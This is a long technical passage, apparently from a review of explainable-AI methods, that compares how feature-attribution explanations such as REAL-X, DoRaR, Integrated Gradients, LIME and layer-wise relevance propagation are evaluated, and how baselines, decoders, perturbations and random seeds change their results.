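On three artificial datasets with a known control-flow feature, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29.

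A poor evaluator can also produce a low score. When each of 784 pixels is kept in training with probability one half, a selection of one pixel practically never occurs, so EVAL-X was effectively untrained on the images that L2X gave it. In a separate check, Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed much like models trained specifically for each subset of features, which makes this less of a concern. However, that check can't be run on every subset of 784 pixels, because each subset would need its own model.

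*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) raises the more basic objection that REAL-X learns which features are useful to its own predictor, and these may not be the features that the explained model uses. The paper's comparison of methods lists REAL-X as giving the same explanation whichever model the user wants to explain. A user could train REAL-X on the explained model's predictions instead of the true labels, but its predictor would still be a surrogate for that model.

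### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem precisely. If $v$ is the set of selected features and $a$ their values, an explanation encodes the label when, for some selections that actually occur,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ \text{selection} = v) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

Knowing that the explainer chose these features changes the prediction, even for someone who already knows their values. In the corner example, a black top-left pixel leaves the probability of A at one half, but knowing that the explainer chose this pixel raises the probability to 1.

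Their definition also exposes a gap in EVAL-X. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three fair coin flips. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explainer limited to one feature shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, so it uses $c$ without showing it. Given only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, but the probability rises to 0.9 when the explainer selects $a$, because it does so only when $c = 1$.

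EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log probability that EVAL-X assigns to the correct label when given the features shown. The explanation that hides $c$ scores −0.44. Always showing $a$ scores −0.61 and always showing $c$ scores −0.69, though neither encodes anything. An explanation that encodes can therefore outrank ones that don't. Puli and colleagues prove that only non-encoding explanations can reach the best possible score. In this example that score is −0.33, and an explanation must show at least two features to reach it.

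The alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts from the score a penalty proportional to how much information the selection adds about the label. With the weight of 20 used in the paper's experiments, the score of the explanation that hides $c$ falls to about −2.5, below both constant explanations. In one experiment, REAL-X could select only one of four image patches, although the task needed two, and it hid the control-flow patch for every image. A separately trained predictor therefore does not prevent encoding when the user demands a very short explanation. This doesn't contradict the earlier results for REAL-X, which allowed longer selections.

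Explanations can also encode the label without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to classify invented film reviews and list the words it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right.

An explanation can score well on EVAL-X even if it was produced without access to how the model works. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that takes only the model's predicted label and picks words typical of that label from a film review. With ten tokens per review, these selections reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. If the model predicted "negative" because of the final sentence, the procedure could still select "awful" from the first, and EVAL-X would also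 predict "negative".

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) argues that widely used methods without a decoder have a related weakness. SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients compute scores for one chosen class, so a list of the highest scores leaves out the evidence against that class. In the paper's example, a patient's notes imply a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. Showing the negative scores as well would reveal the omission.

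### DoRaR and the features left out

Qin and colleagues' own method, DoRaR (double-sided remove and reconstruct), checks the features the selector leaves out as well as those it keeps. In the corner example, the hidden part of the image still contains the whole object, which shows that the explanation missed something.

DoRaR keeps the explained classifier fixed and trains three networks. The selector chooses a set number of image squares. One generator rebuilds the full image from the chosen squares, and another rebuilds it from the remaining ones. The explained classifier then runs on both rebuilt images. If $P$ is the classifier's prediction loss on a rebuilt image and $R$ is the image's reconstruction error, the selector minimises

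$$(1-\alpha)\,(P_{\text{kept}} + \beta R_{\text{kept}}) - \alpha\,(P_{\text{removed}} + \beta R_{\text{removed}})$$

The minus sign means that the selector does best when the removed squares are useless for rebuilding and classifying the image. Before passing an image to the generators, DoRaR fills its gaps with pixel values drawn at random from the training data. A solid black or grey filling would reveal the shape of the selection, and a generator could use that shape to identify the class and produce a suitable digit.

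On MNIST, Qin and colleagues had each method select 24 of 49 squares and trained new generators to evaluate the result. The classifier being explained was 93% accurate on the original images. VIBI is another method that trains its selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy from kept squares | Accuracy from removed squares |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 83.2% | 76.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 71.3% | 82.1% |
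| REAL-X | 89.0% | 72.8% |
| VIBI | 89.6% | 40.1% |
| DoRaR | 89.1% | 13.0% |

The three trained selectors differ much more in accuracy on the removed squares than on the kept ones. DoRaR's accuracy on the removed squares is low partly because it was trained on that same measure. The check is not very informative when only four squares are selected, because the remaining 45 squares gave accuracies between 88% and 91% for every method.

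The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show how much a decoder can affect such a test. The classifier being explained was right on 95% of the original photographs. When a method selected 4 of the 64 squares, the generator rebuilt the image from the other 60. The classifier was right on only 49% to 52% of these rebuilt images, whichever method made the selection. Removing 4 squares could hardly cause such a large drop for every method, so most of the drop probably came from the simple generators. Differences of one or two points between methods in this test are therefore weak evidence about the classifier.

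The penalty on removed features can also distort a correct explanation. If the model uses only one of two identical features and only that one is removed, the generator can restore it from the other. The selector therefore does better by selecting both.

### Filling in a removed feature

DoRaR uses generators because hiding features produces inputs unlike any the classifier has trained on, and the classifier's behaviour on such inputs can be arbitrary. If its accuracy drops sharply when a feature is set to zero, the feature may be important, or the zeros may have made the input too different from the training data. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath add that unnatural inputs make explanations easier to attack. For example, a developer could build a model that recognises these inputs and behaves harmlessly whenever someone tries to explain it.

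A generative decoder avoids unrealistic inputs by filling in missing features with plausible values, but it can assign credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and the model returns $x_2$. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the decoder fills in $x_2 = 1$ when given only $x_1 = 1$, so the model returns 1. Adding either feature first raises the output by 1, and adding the other then changes nothing, so each feature has a Shapley value of one half.

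A second model shows the opposite risk. It also returns $x_2$, but adds 3 whenever $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 0.5, which never happens in the data. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Model | Shapley, baseline filling | Shapley, decoder filling | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Returns $x_2$, plus 3 if $x_1 > x_2 + 0.5$ | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

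Baseline filling runs the second model on the impossible input (1, 0), and the output of 3 largely determines the scores. The decoder never produces that input, so explanations that use it can't distinguish the two models. Integrated Gradients gives the expected answer in both rows because the two features stay equal along its path. With another baseline, such as (0, 1), the path would also include impossible inputs.

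The score for $x_1$ depends on how well the decoder predicts $x_2$. If the decoder fills in $x_2 = r x_1$, the first model's scores are $r/2$ and $1 - r/2$. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the best prediction has $r = 0.9$ and the scores are 0.45 and 0.55. A poor decoder with $r = 0.2$ gives 0.1 and 0.9, which is closer to how the model works. Improving the decoder therefore makes the explanation reflect the model less and the relationships in the data more.

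Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Some prefer the interventional approach, which sets the missing features independently of the known ones. Others prefer the observational approach, which draws missing values that fit the known ones, as the decoder does. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the better choice depends on the application. If a bank's model uses only income, telling an applicant that house prices accounted for half of the decision is misleading. But a researcher choosing between two blood tests may want to know that either one predicts the disease, even if a particular model uses only one of them.

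Training an explainer on the model's predictions instead of the true labels does not ensure that its explanations describe the model. Puli and colleagues recommend this change for explaining a model rather than the data. But in the example with equal features, $x_1$ predicts the first model's output perfectly. An explanation that always selects $x_1$ is non-encoding by their definition and gets the best possible score from an ideal evaluator, although the model never reads $x_1$. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) similarly distinguishes describing a fixed predictor from matching the measured effect of an intervention, and adds that a good overall prediction score establishes neither.

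### Randomising weights and deleting features

One test of fidelity replaces the explained model's weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the explanation looks the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. For $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), replacing the weights with 0.1 and 3 changes the Integrated Gradients scores from 2 and 1 to 0.1 and 3. An amortised explainer fails this test unless someone retrains it.

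Methods that use no decoder can also fail. Jethani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others in which explanations still looked acceptable when the model's parameters or its training labels were random. Gradient maps can follow the outlines of an object even if the network has learned nothing about it.

The test can detect an explanation that doesn't depend on the model, but passing it doesn't show that the scores are right. For example, if a decoder halves one readable feature, the scores still change when the model's weights change, so they pass the test despite the decoder's error.

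Deletion and insertion tests also run the explained model, so they can expose a ranking that doesn't match the model's responses. But those responses depend on what replaces the deleted features. The second model in the table above returns $x_2$ for every real input. With baseline filling, deleting $x_2$ first gives outputs of 3 and then 0, an average of 1.5, while deleting $x_1$ first gives 1 and then 0, an average of 0.5. Lower is better, so the ranking that puts $x_1$ first scores better. With decoder filling, both orders average 0.5. A bad deletion score can therefore come from the explainer, the filling or the model's response to an unnatural input, and the score alone doesn't show which.

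### Retraining the model

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deals with unnatural inputs by training a new model on them. It removes the highest-scoring features from every image before training, and counts a large fall in accuracy as evidence for the explanation. In the original results, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing features at random.

But the new model may rely on features that the old one ignored. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies and the old model uses $x_2$, removing $x_2$ is correct, but the new model can use $x_1$ instead and lose no accuracy. A retrained model can also learn a code from the positions of the removed features. In the coin example, Puli and colleagues show that ROAR gives its best possible score to the explanation that hides $c$. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that simple processing that doesn't use the model, such as blurring,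 often improves a map's score, and proves that maps carrying less information about the model can score better.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another source of distortion. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive scores first and leaves those with large negative scores until last. A feature shared by two classes may have a negative score for one class because it supports the other more strongly, yet it still helps a new model recognise the first. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-scoring features instead of removing them. They also fine-tune only the explained model's last layer, which ties the test more closely to the original model and makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining.

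Their combined measure is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-scoring features and one for removing those with the largest absolute scores. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses a related design that compares models retrained on the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring features. The table gives Cai and colleagues' results for two ImageNet classifiers, where higher values are better. None of the methods uses a trained decoder.

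| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients does well on ResNet50 but almost fails on SwinT, a vision transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that much of its path may cross regions where the gradient is nearly flat, or that interactions between features may cancel along the path. Their example is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients scores both features zero, although changing either one alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are also zero, so the problem isn't specific to gradients. The smoothed version, which adds noise to the path, recovers on SwinT without an auxiliary network.

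These results need some caution. Cai and colleagues expected from theory that Integrated Gradients would come first, and when it did in their smaller experiments, they took this as a sign that their test was good. The test also removes features by setting them to the baseline, which suits methods that use a baseline. They object to generative filling because the user loses control over exactly what changes. Fine-tuning the last layer reduces the new model's influence but doesn't remove it, so even this version can't cleanly separate an explainer's errors from the classifier's behaviour.

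### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can plant the right explanation in the data instead of inferring it. Qin and colleagues recorded 18 people making a set pattern of mouse movements 2,437 times. In half of the recordings, they replaced 16 consecutive points of the last movement with four straight segments, keeping the same start and end. A classifier learned to recognise the altered recordings with 99.78% accuracy. Each explanation method then selected four segments of four points, and its score is the percentage of the selected points that had been altered.

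| Method | Trains an explainer for later inputs | Selection on the altered points |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | no | 79.2% |
| DoRaR | yes | 76.5% |
| Gradient | no | 32.7% |
| REAL-X | yes | 25.4% |
| LIME | no, fits a small local surrogate | 21.0% |
| Guided Feature Inversion | no, searches for each input | 13.3% |
| VIBI | yes | 0% |

VIBI's own predictor was 97% accurate on these recordings, although none of the points it selected were among the altered ones, which is strong evidence of encoding. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and needs no training, did slightly better than DoRaR. The differences among trained methods and among untrained methods are far larger than the gap between SmoothGrad and DoRaR, so the test gives little reason to prefer either group. DoRaR was much faster, taking 0.17 seconds to explain 100 MNIST images, compared with 29 seconds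 for SmoothGrad.

The planted answer describes the data and only loosely constrains what the classifier uses. A classifier this accurate must use some of the altered points, but it may need only one of the four straight segments. A faithful explanation could then find that segment every time and still score only 25% if its other choices fell elsewhere. The artificial datasets on which REAL-X always found the control-flow feature have the same limitation.

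Building the explained model by hand removes this uncertainty. For $z = 2x_1 + x_2$, the right scores follow from the weights, and any method that claims to describe the model should give a score of zero to a feature with a weight of zero. This works less well when features interact, because knowing that the model computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$ does not settle how to divide the credit between the two features. A fair test would therefore rely mainly on additive models and on features that the model ignores.

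### An experiment that changes only the decoder

None of these studies compares attributions with and without a decoder on the same explained model when the correct attributions are known. Jung and colleagues changed only the decoder in their study of digits, but nobody knew the correct attributions for their t-SNE map. Qin and colleagues planted a known answer, but the methods they compared differ in many ways besides whether they use a decoder.

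A suitable experiment could start with a hand-built model that returns $x_2$, and with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and correlation 0.9. Because the researchers chose the distribution, they can fill in missing values exactly, as well as with a trained decoder. If the trained decoder had learned to fill in $x_2 = 0.6x_1$, the Shapley values at (1, 1) would be 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.7 for $x_2$.

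| How missing values are set | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the known feature | 0 | 1 |
| From the exact distribution | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| By the trained decoder | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The difference of 0.45 between the first two rows comes from whether the explanation is true to the model or to the data. The difference of 0.15 between the last two is the decoder's error. Without the middle row, the trained decoder would seem wrong by 0.30, and a perfect decoder would look worse than this one.

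The researchers should then swap the model for one that returns $x_1$ and repeat the calculation on the same data. The correct scores become 1 and 0. An amortised explainer, retrained for the new model with several random seeds, should reverse its scores too. If the scores stay the same, they reflect the correlation in the data or the explainer's training, not the model.

The same design could work for images if a drawing program generates shapes of known size and position. The program is then an exact decoder from readable features to pixels, and researchers can replace it with a trained decoder while keeping everything else fixed. The explained model could count white pixels, so its output would depend on a shape's size but not on its position, as long as the shape stays inside the frame. If size and position vary independently, any attribution to position that appears only with the trained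 decoder would be due to that decoder's error.

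## How far the user's choices decide the result

An experiment with a drawing program could measure the error of one trained decoder, but retraining it from another random seed might produce a different error. Critics argue that this makes decoder-based explanations arbitrary. Defenders reply that Integrated Gradients, LIME and other decoder-free methods also depend on settings that someone has to choose.

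### Two lists of choices

The table lists the main choices on each side. Entries in the same row are not counterparts.

| With a trained decoder | What it affects | Without one | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | What the decoder can represent | Baseline | What each feature is compared with |
| Code size | How much information the code can keep | Perturbation | What replaces a removed feature |
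| Loss weights | Which goal training favours | Neighbourhood width | How far from the input the method tests the model |
| Training data | Which features the decoder expects together | Layer | Which stage of the computation the scores describe |
| Random seed | Which of many possible solutions training reaches | Output to explain | Which quantity the scores account for |
| Stopping point | How closely the decoder fits its data | | |

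Training a decoder doesn't remove all of the user's choices. With the semantic Shapley values of de Mijolla and colleagues, for example, the decoder replaces only the rule for filling in missing features. The user still chooses which output to explain and which photographs to splice with the original.

What a change in the scores means also depends on which choice caused it. Scores relative to a black image and scores relative to a blurred one measure different things, so both can be right. A new random seed doesn't change what is being measured, so any change it causes is noise. The architecture and stopping point should not matter either, which supports the critics. In the decoder's favour, a user can compare some of its settings by their reconstruction error on held-out data, but no such measurement can identify the right baseline.

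### Four baselines for one product

Suppose the model returns $x_1x_2$ and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), both features rise together. The gradient for each feature equals the value of the other, which averages one half along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5. From a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value and scores 0, while $x_2$ gets the whole output. For any baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, the scores are

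$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b_1)(1+b_2), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b_2)(1+b_1)$$

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

All four baselines follow Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to choose one where the output is close to zero, and the scores add up to 1 every time, so neither check can determine which baseline to use. Averaging over several baselines still leaves the user to decide which ones to include. The average of the first two rows is 0.25 and 0.75, and adding the third row changes it to 0.5 and 0.5.

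In the last row, $x_1$ has a negative score because it falls from 2 to 1 along the path. The choice of baseline can also change the signs of scores in real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline could give most features opposite signs for the same model and input. They consider the usual zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They see dependence on the baseline as a defect only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones.

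### What replaces a removed region

The choice of perturbation can change an explanation just as much. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark. They altered one region at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. They kept the network the same but varied the size and shape of the regions and tried five ways of replacing their contents.

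Filling regions with the darkest value in the image produced maps that marked mostly dry land as important, because the filling resembled water and disrupted the network's predictions wherever it covered land. Filling regions with the average background value made water count as evidence for the flood in some images and against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within each region made the maps highlight the shoreline, because it mixed water with land there.

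A deletion test showed that the darkest-value maps were poor guides to which regions the network relied on. Removing the top-ranked regions barely affected the predictions until the deletion reached the water. In images with little water, this happened only after 85–95% of the highest-ranked area had been removed. With maps made using the average background value, predictions collapsed early in two of the five groups of images, as they should, but results for the other three were much like those for the darkest-value maps. The test also required choosing what to fill the deleted regions with. Random noise made the network detect water wherever it was applied, so the researchers replaced water with average background and background with average water. The first replacement was also one of the fillings under test, which may have favoured the maps made with it.

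Neighbourhood width can reverse a ranking even when the method makes no mistake. Suppose the model returns $x_1^3 + 5x_2$, and a LIME-style linear model is fitted to the four points where each feature is either $1-h$ or $1+h$. The coefficient of $x_2$ is always 5, while the coefficient of $x_1$ is

$$\frac{(1+h)^3 - (1-h)^3}{2h} = 3 + h^2$$

With $h = 1$, the score for $x_1$ is 4, so $x_2$ ranks first. With $h = 2$, the score for $x_1$ is 7, so $x_1$ ranks first. The narrow fit describes how the model responds to small changes in the input, and the wide fit describes how it responds to large ones.

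### Different rules for different layers

As layer-wise relevance propagation works back through a network, it divides each unit's score among the units that feed it. In a common version, an input with activation $a_j$ and weight $w_j$ receives a share proportional to

$$a_j\big(w_j + \gamma\max(w_j, 0)\big)$$

where the user chooses $\gamma$. For a unit that computes $2x_1 - x_2$ at (1, 1), the output is 1. With $\gamma = 0$ the scores are 2 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$ they are 1.33 and −0.33, and as $\gamma$ grows they approach 1 and 0. A reader who saw only the last pair would conclude that $x_2$ had no effect.

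The parameter $\gamma$ can take a different value in each layer of a network. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, divided an image classifier into four groups of layers and tried six values of $\gamma$ in each group. They tested every combination on the original network and again after merging its normalisation layers into neighbouring layers, for a total of $2 \times 6^4 = 2{,}592$ configurations. The best settings depended on whether they scored the heat maps on fidelity, the location of the highlighted pixels or sparseness, and these settings produced different heat maps. In the earliest layers, however, high values did best on all three measures.

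Merging layers without changing a network's output can still change the attribution scores. For one version of the attribution method, merging layers in DenseNet-121 reduced sensitivity to small input changes from 0.63 to 0.19. The explanation therefore depended partly on how the network was written. Integrated Gradients avoids this dependence because it uses only the gradients of the function the network computes.

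### The output, and formulas that decode it

Attribution methods usually explain a single number, but some models predict a direction. A network that estimates where a person is looking produces a vector of raw coordinates $z$. A fixed formula, $z/\lVert z \rVert$, then scales the vector to length 1, so $z$ and $2z$ give the same prediction. If the user explains a raw coordinate, an input that only lengthens the vector can receive credit even though it can't affect the prediction.

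Zaqy and Bent illustrate the problem with a model whose raw output is $e^b(\sin a, \cos a)$, where $a$ sets the angle and $b$ sets only the length. Suppose $(a, b)$ moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(\pi/2, 1)$. The first raw coordinate rises from 0 to 2.72, and Integrated Gradients attributes 1.48 of this to $a$ and 1.24 to $b$. If the user explains the angle instead, it attributes the whole change of 1.57 to $a$.

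They also give an exact condition for avoiding this error. Let $s(z)$ be the number that the user explains, and multiply the raw output by any smooth positive factor $c(x)$ that equals 1 at the input of interest. The predicted direction stays the same for every input, but the gradient of $s$ with respect to the input gains the term

$$\langle z, \nabla s(z)\rangle\,\nabla c(x)$$

This term is zero for every $c$ only if $\langle z, \nabla s(z)\rangle = 0$, which means that a small increase in the length of $z$ leaves $s$ unchanged.

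Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because any single number misses some changes in the prediction. At every length, there are at least two directions at which a smooth $s$ does not respond to a small turn, because a smooth function on a circle or sphere is flat at its highest and lowest points. For example, $\sin a + \cos a$ is flat at 45 degrees, so its gradient there would give $a$ no credit for turning the prediction. Zaqy and Bent avoid choosing one number by following all the directions in which the prediction can move and combining the results, which takes several backward passes through the network.

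A test of the idea used artificial images in which one half determined a vector's direction and the other half only its length. Separate parts of the network processed the two halves. For directions in three dimensions, Grad-CAM applied to the raw outputs put 72% of its attribution on the half that could not affect the prediction. Accounting for the formula reduced this to less than 0.1%. When a single network processed both halves, the difference almost disappeared, so the error depends on the network as well as the choice of output.

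Zaqy and Bent deleted the highest-scoring pixels from real images and measured how much the prediction changed. A larger change indicates that the network's prediction depended on those pixels.

| Task | Sum of raw coordinates | One number that ignores discarded information | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, 10% of pixels deleted | 4.52° | not tested | 6.50° |
| Object rotation, average over 10–90% deleted | 48.9° | 49.2° | 63.0° |

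In the second row, ignoring the discarded information gains almost nothing as long as the explanation uses a single number. The advantage comes from keeping all the directions. But the gaze result comes from photographs of one person, and covering patches of the image found more influential pixels in another test. On a task of reading the time of day from plant photographs, accounting for the formula improved Grad-CAM on two networks and worsened it on two others.

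A user who trains no decoder still has to decide how an explanation of an ordinary classifier should treat softmax, the formula that converts raw class scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an explanation of one raw score can credit an input that only raises all the scores equally.

### Disagreement between methods

Switching to another attribution method usually changes several settings at once. The resulting explanations can differ, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Sarpong and Commey compared six methods on four tasks and report a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features identically.

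This figure is weaker evidence against attribution than it seems. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods can reveal something about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, path, perturbations and definition of a missing feature. Otherwise they measure different things, and their results need not agree. Related methods sometimes agree well. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found high correlations among gradient methods more elaborate than the plain gradient.

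Which attribution methods disagree most also varies with the model. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of methods by how much they disagreed, then compared the rankings across models. The correlation was only about 0.65 for disagreement about which features matter most. Two methods that agree on one model may therefore disagree on another.

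*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of method and settings. It searches for the best explanation of why a language model matched a social media post to a claim that fact-checkers had already examined. The paper compares eleven methods, none of which trained a decoder. Faithfulness, measured by removing words, ranged only from 0.927 to 0.967, with nine methods above 0.94. Plausibility, which is how well the highlighted words match those that human annotators marked, varied more, from 0.354 to 0.675.

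The tool recommended occlusion, which hides a few words at a time, because it had the best average of the two scores. The methods differ little in faithfulness, so plausibility largely decides which one has the best average. Gradient SHAP was slightly more faithful than occlusion, but occlusion still ranks first whenever plausibility has more than about 8% of the weight. The search procedure also affected the recommendation. When Kriš and colleagues treated the two scores as separate goals, two search algorithms chose occlusion and two others chose a gradient method.

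The annotators' words show what people expect, which may not be what the model used. The same is true of the outlines that people drew on the pet photographs in the tests of SALVAGE. Plausibility also does not measure whether users understood the explanation, since nobody tested that.

### Retraining the explainer

An amortised explainer gives the same scores each time it receives the same input, so running it repeatedly makes it look perfectly stable, even though its training involves randomness. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) trained a network to predict Shapley values on Yelp reviews and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, repeated the training with five seeds, and computed the average rank correlation between training runs.

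| Share of training data | MNLI | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Only the last row isolates the effect of the seed, because the runs in the other rows also used different samples of the data. The paper describes the explainer as stable even with 10% of the data, which is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.45 and 0.40. More data helps, but changing only the seed still alters the ranking noticeably.

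Other trained networks also vary. Paulo and Belrose found that many of a sparse autoencoder's latents change with the random seed, and Mamalakis and colleagues' diffusion and transformer optimisers differed widely in stability.

The random seed can also change the explanation when no reusable network is trained. GNNExplainer, which explains models that work on graphs, searches for the important parts of each graph separately. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran it three times on the same model. The number of parts that two selections shared was about half the number that appeared in at least one of them, so two selections of equal size would share about two-thirds of their parts. Decoder-free methods such as Integrated Gradients have no seed, so the same settings always give the same scores.

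### A procedure for checking sensitivity

A user can measure how much these choices matter in a particular case. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the change in the rank of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features, then, with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a model returns $5x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 + x_5$ and every feature is 1. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Raising the baseline for $x_1$ to 0.5 lowers its score to 2.5 and moves it from first place to third, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ each move up one place. The squared rank changes sum to 6, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.7 between the two rankings. The correlation can therefore be fairly high even when the most important feature changes.

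The following steps apply with or without a decoder.

1. Before looking at any explanation, write down the model, the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and a default for every setting with a reason for it.
2. Measure the noise at the default settings. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each method 50 times on each data point. A trained decoder needs retraining with several seeds instead, because running it again won't reveal the noise.
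3. Increase the number of samples or integration steps until the scores settle, so that approximation error doesn't look like an effect of the settings.
4. Change one choice at a time to other values that someone could reasonably defend, and keep everything else fixed.
5. For each change, compute the rank correlation with the default scores on many inputs. Report the lowest and highest values as well as the median, and note whether the top features or their signs changed.

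*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) explains that the standard agreement measures rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Changing a score from 3 to −3 would therefore not change the feature's rank, so the signs need a separate check.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) applies the one-at-a-time rule to randomness. It varies the seed used to train the model while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then keeps the model fixed and varies the background data that SHAP samples. A user can compare the results to decide whether to stabilise the model or the explainer. But varying one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. In the experiment by Pahde and colleagues, the best $\gamma$ for the early layers depended on whether they had merged the normalisation layers. If two choices each have a large effect, the user should also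 vary them together.

A user should never choose settings because the attribution map looks right. A developer who expects a classifier to rely on the animal in a photo will prefer settings that highlight the animal, even if the classifier relies on the snow behind it. Schlegel and Hänsch likewise warn against picking convenient maps when different perturbations disagree. Jung and colleagues took a related risk when they chose LIMEADE's main setting because it gave the best attributions, although this choice favoured a rival to their own method. It is safer to choose settings for reasons given in advance, or by a fidelity test on inputs that the final evaluation doesn't use.

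### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies varies both lists of choices on the same model. An experiment that did would explain the same output of one model, on the same inputs, with and without a decoder. Researchers would vary the architecture, code size, loss weights, training data, seed and stopping point for the decoder-based explanation, and the baseline, perturbation, neighbourhood width and layer for the decoder-free one. They would report the range of rank correlations for each choice.

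The existing correlations, 0.77 between retrained explainers and below 0.5 between attribution methods, can't replace this experiment because they come from different models and data. The first also reflects only a change of seed, not a change of method like the second. Researchers would need to fix the range of each setting in advance, since either approach would look unstable if tested over a wide enough range.
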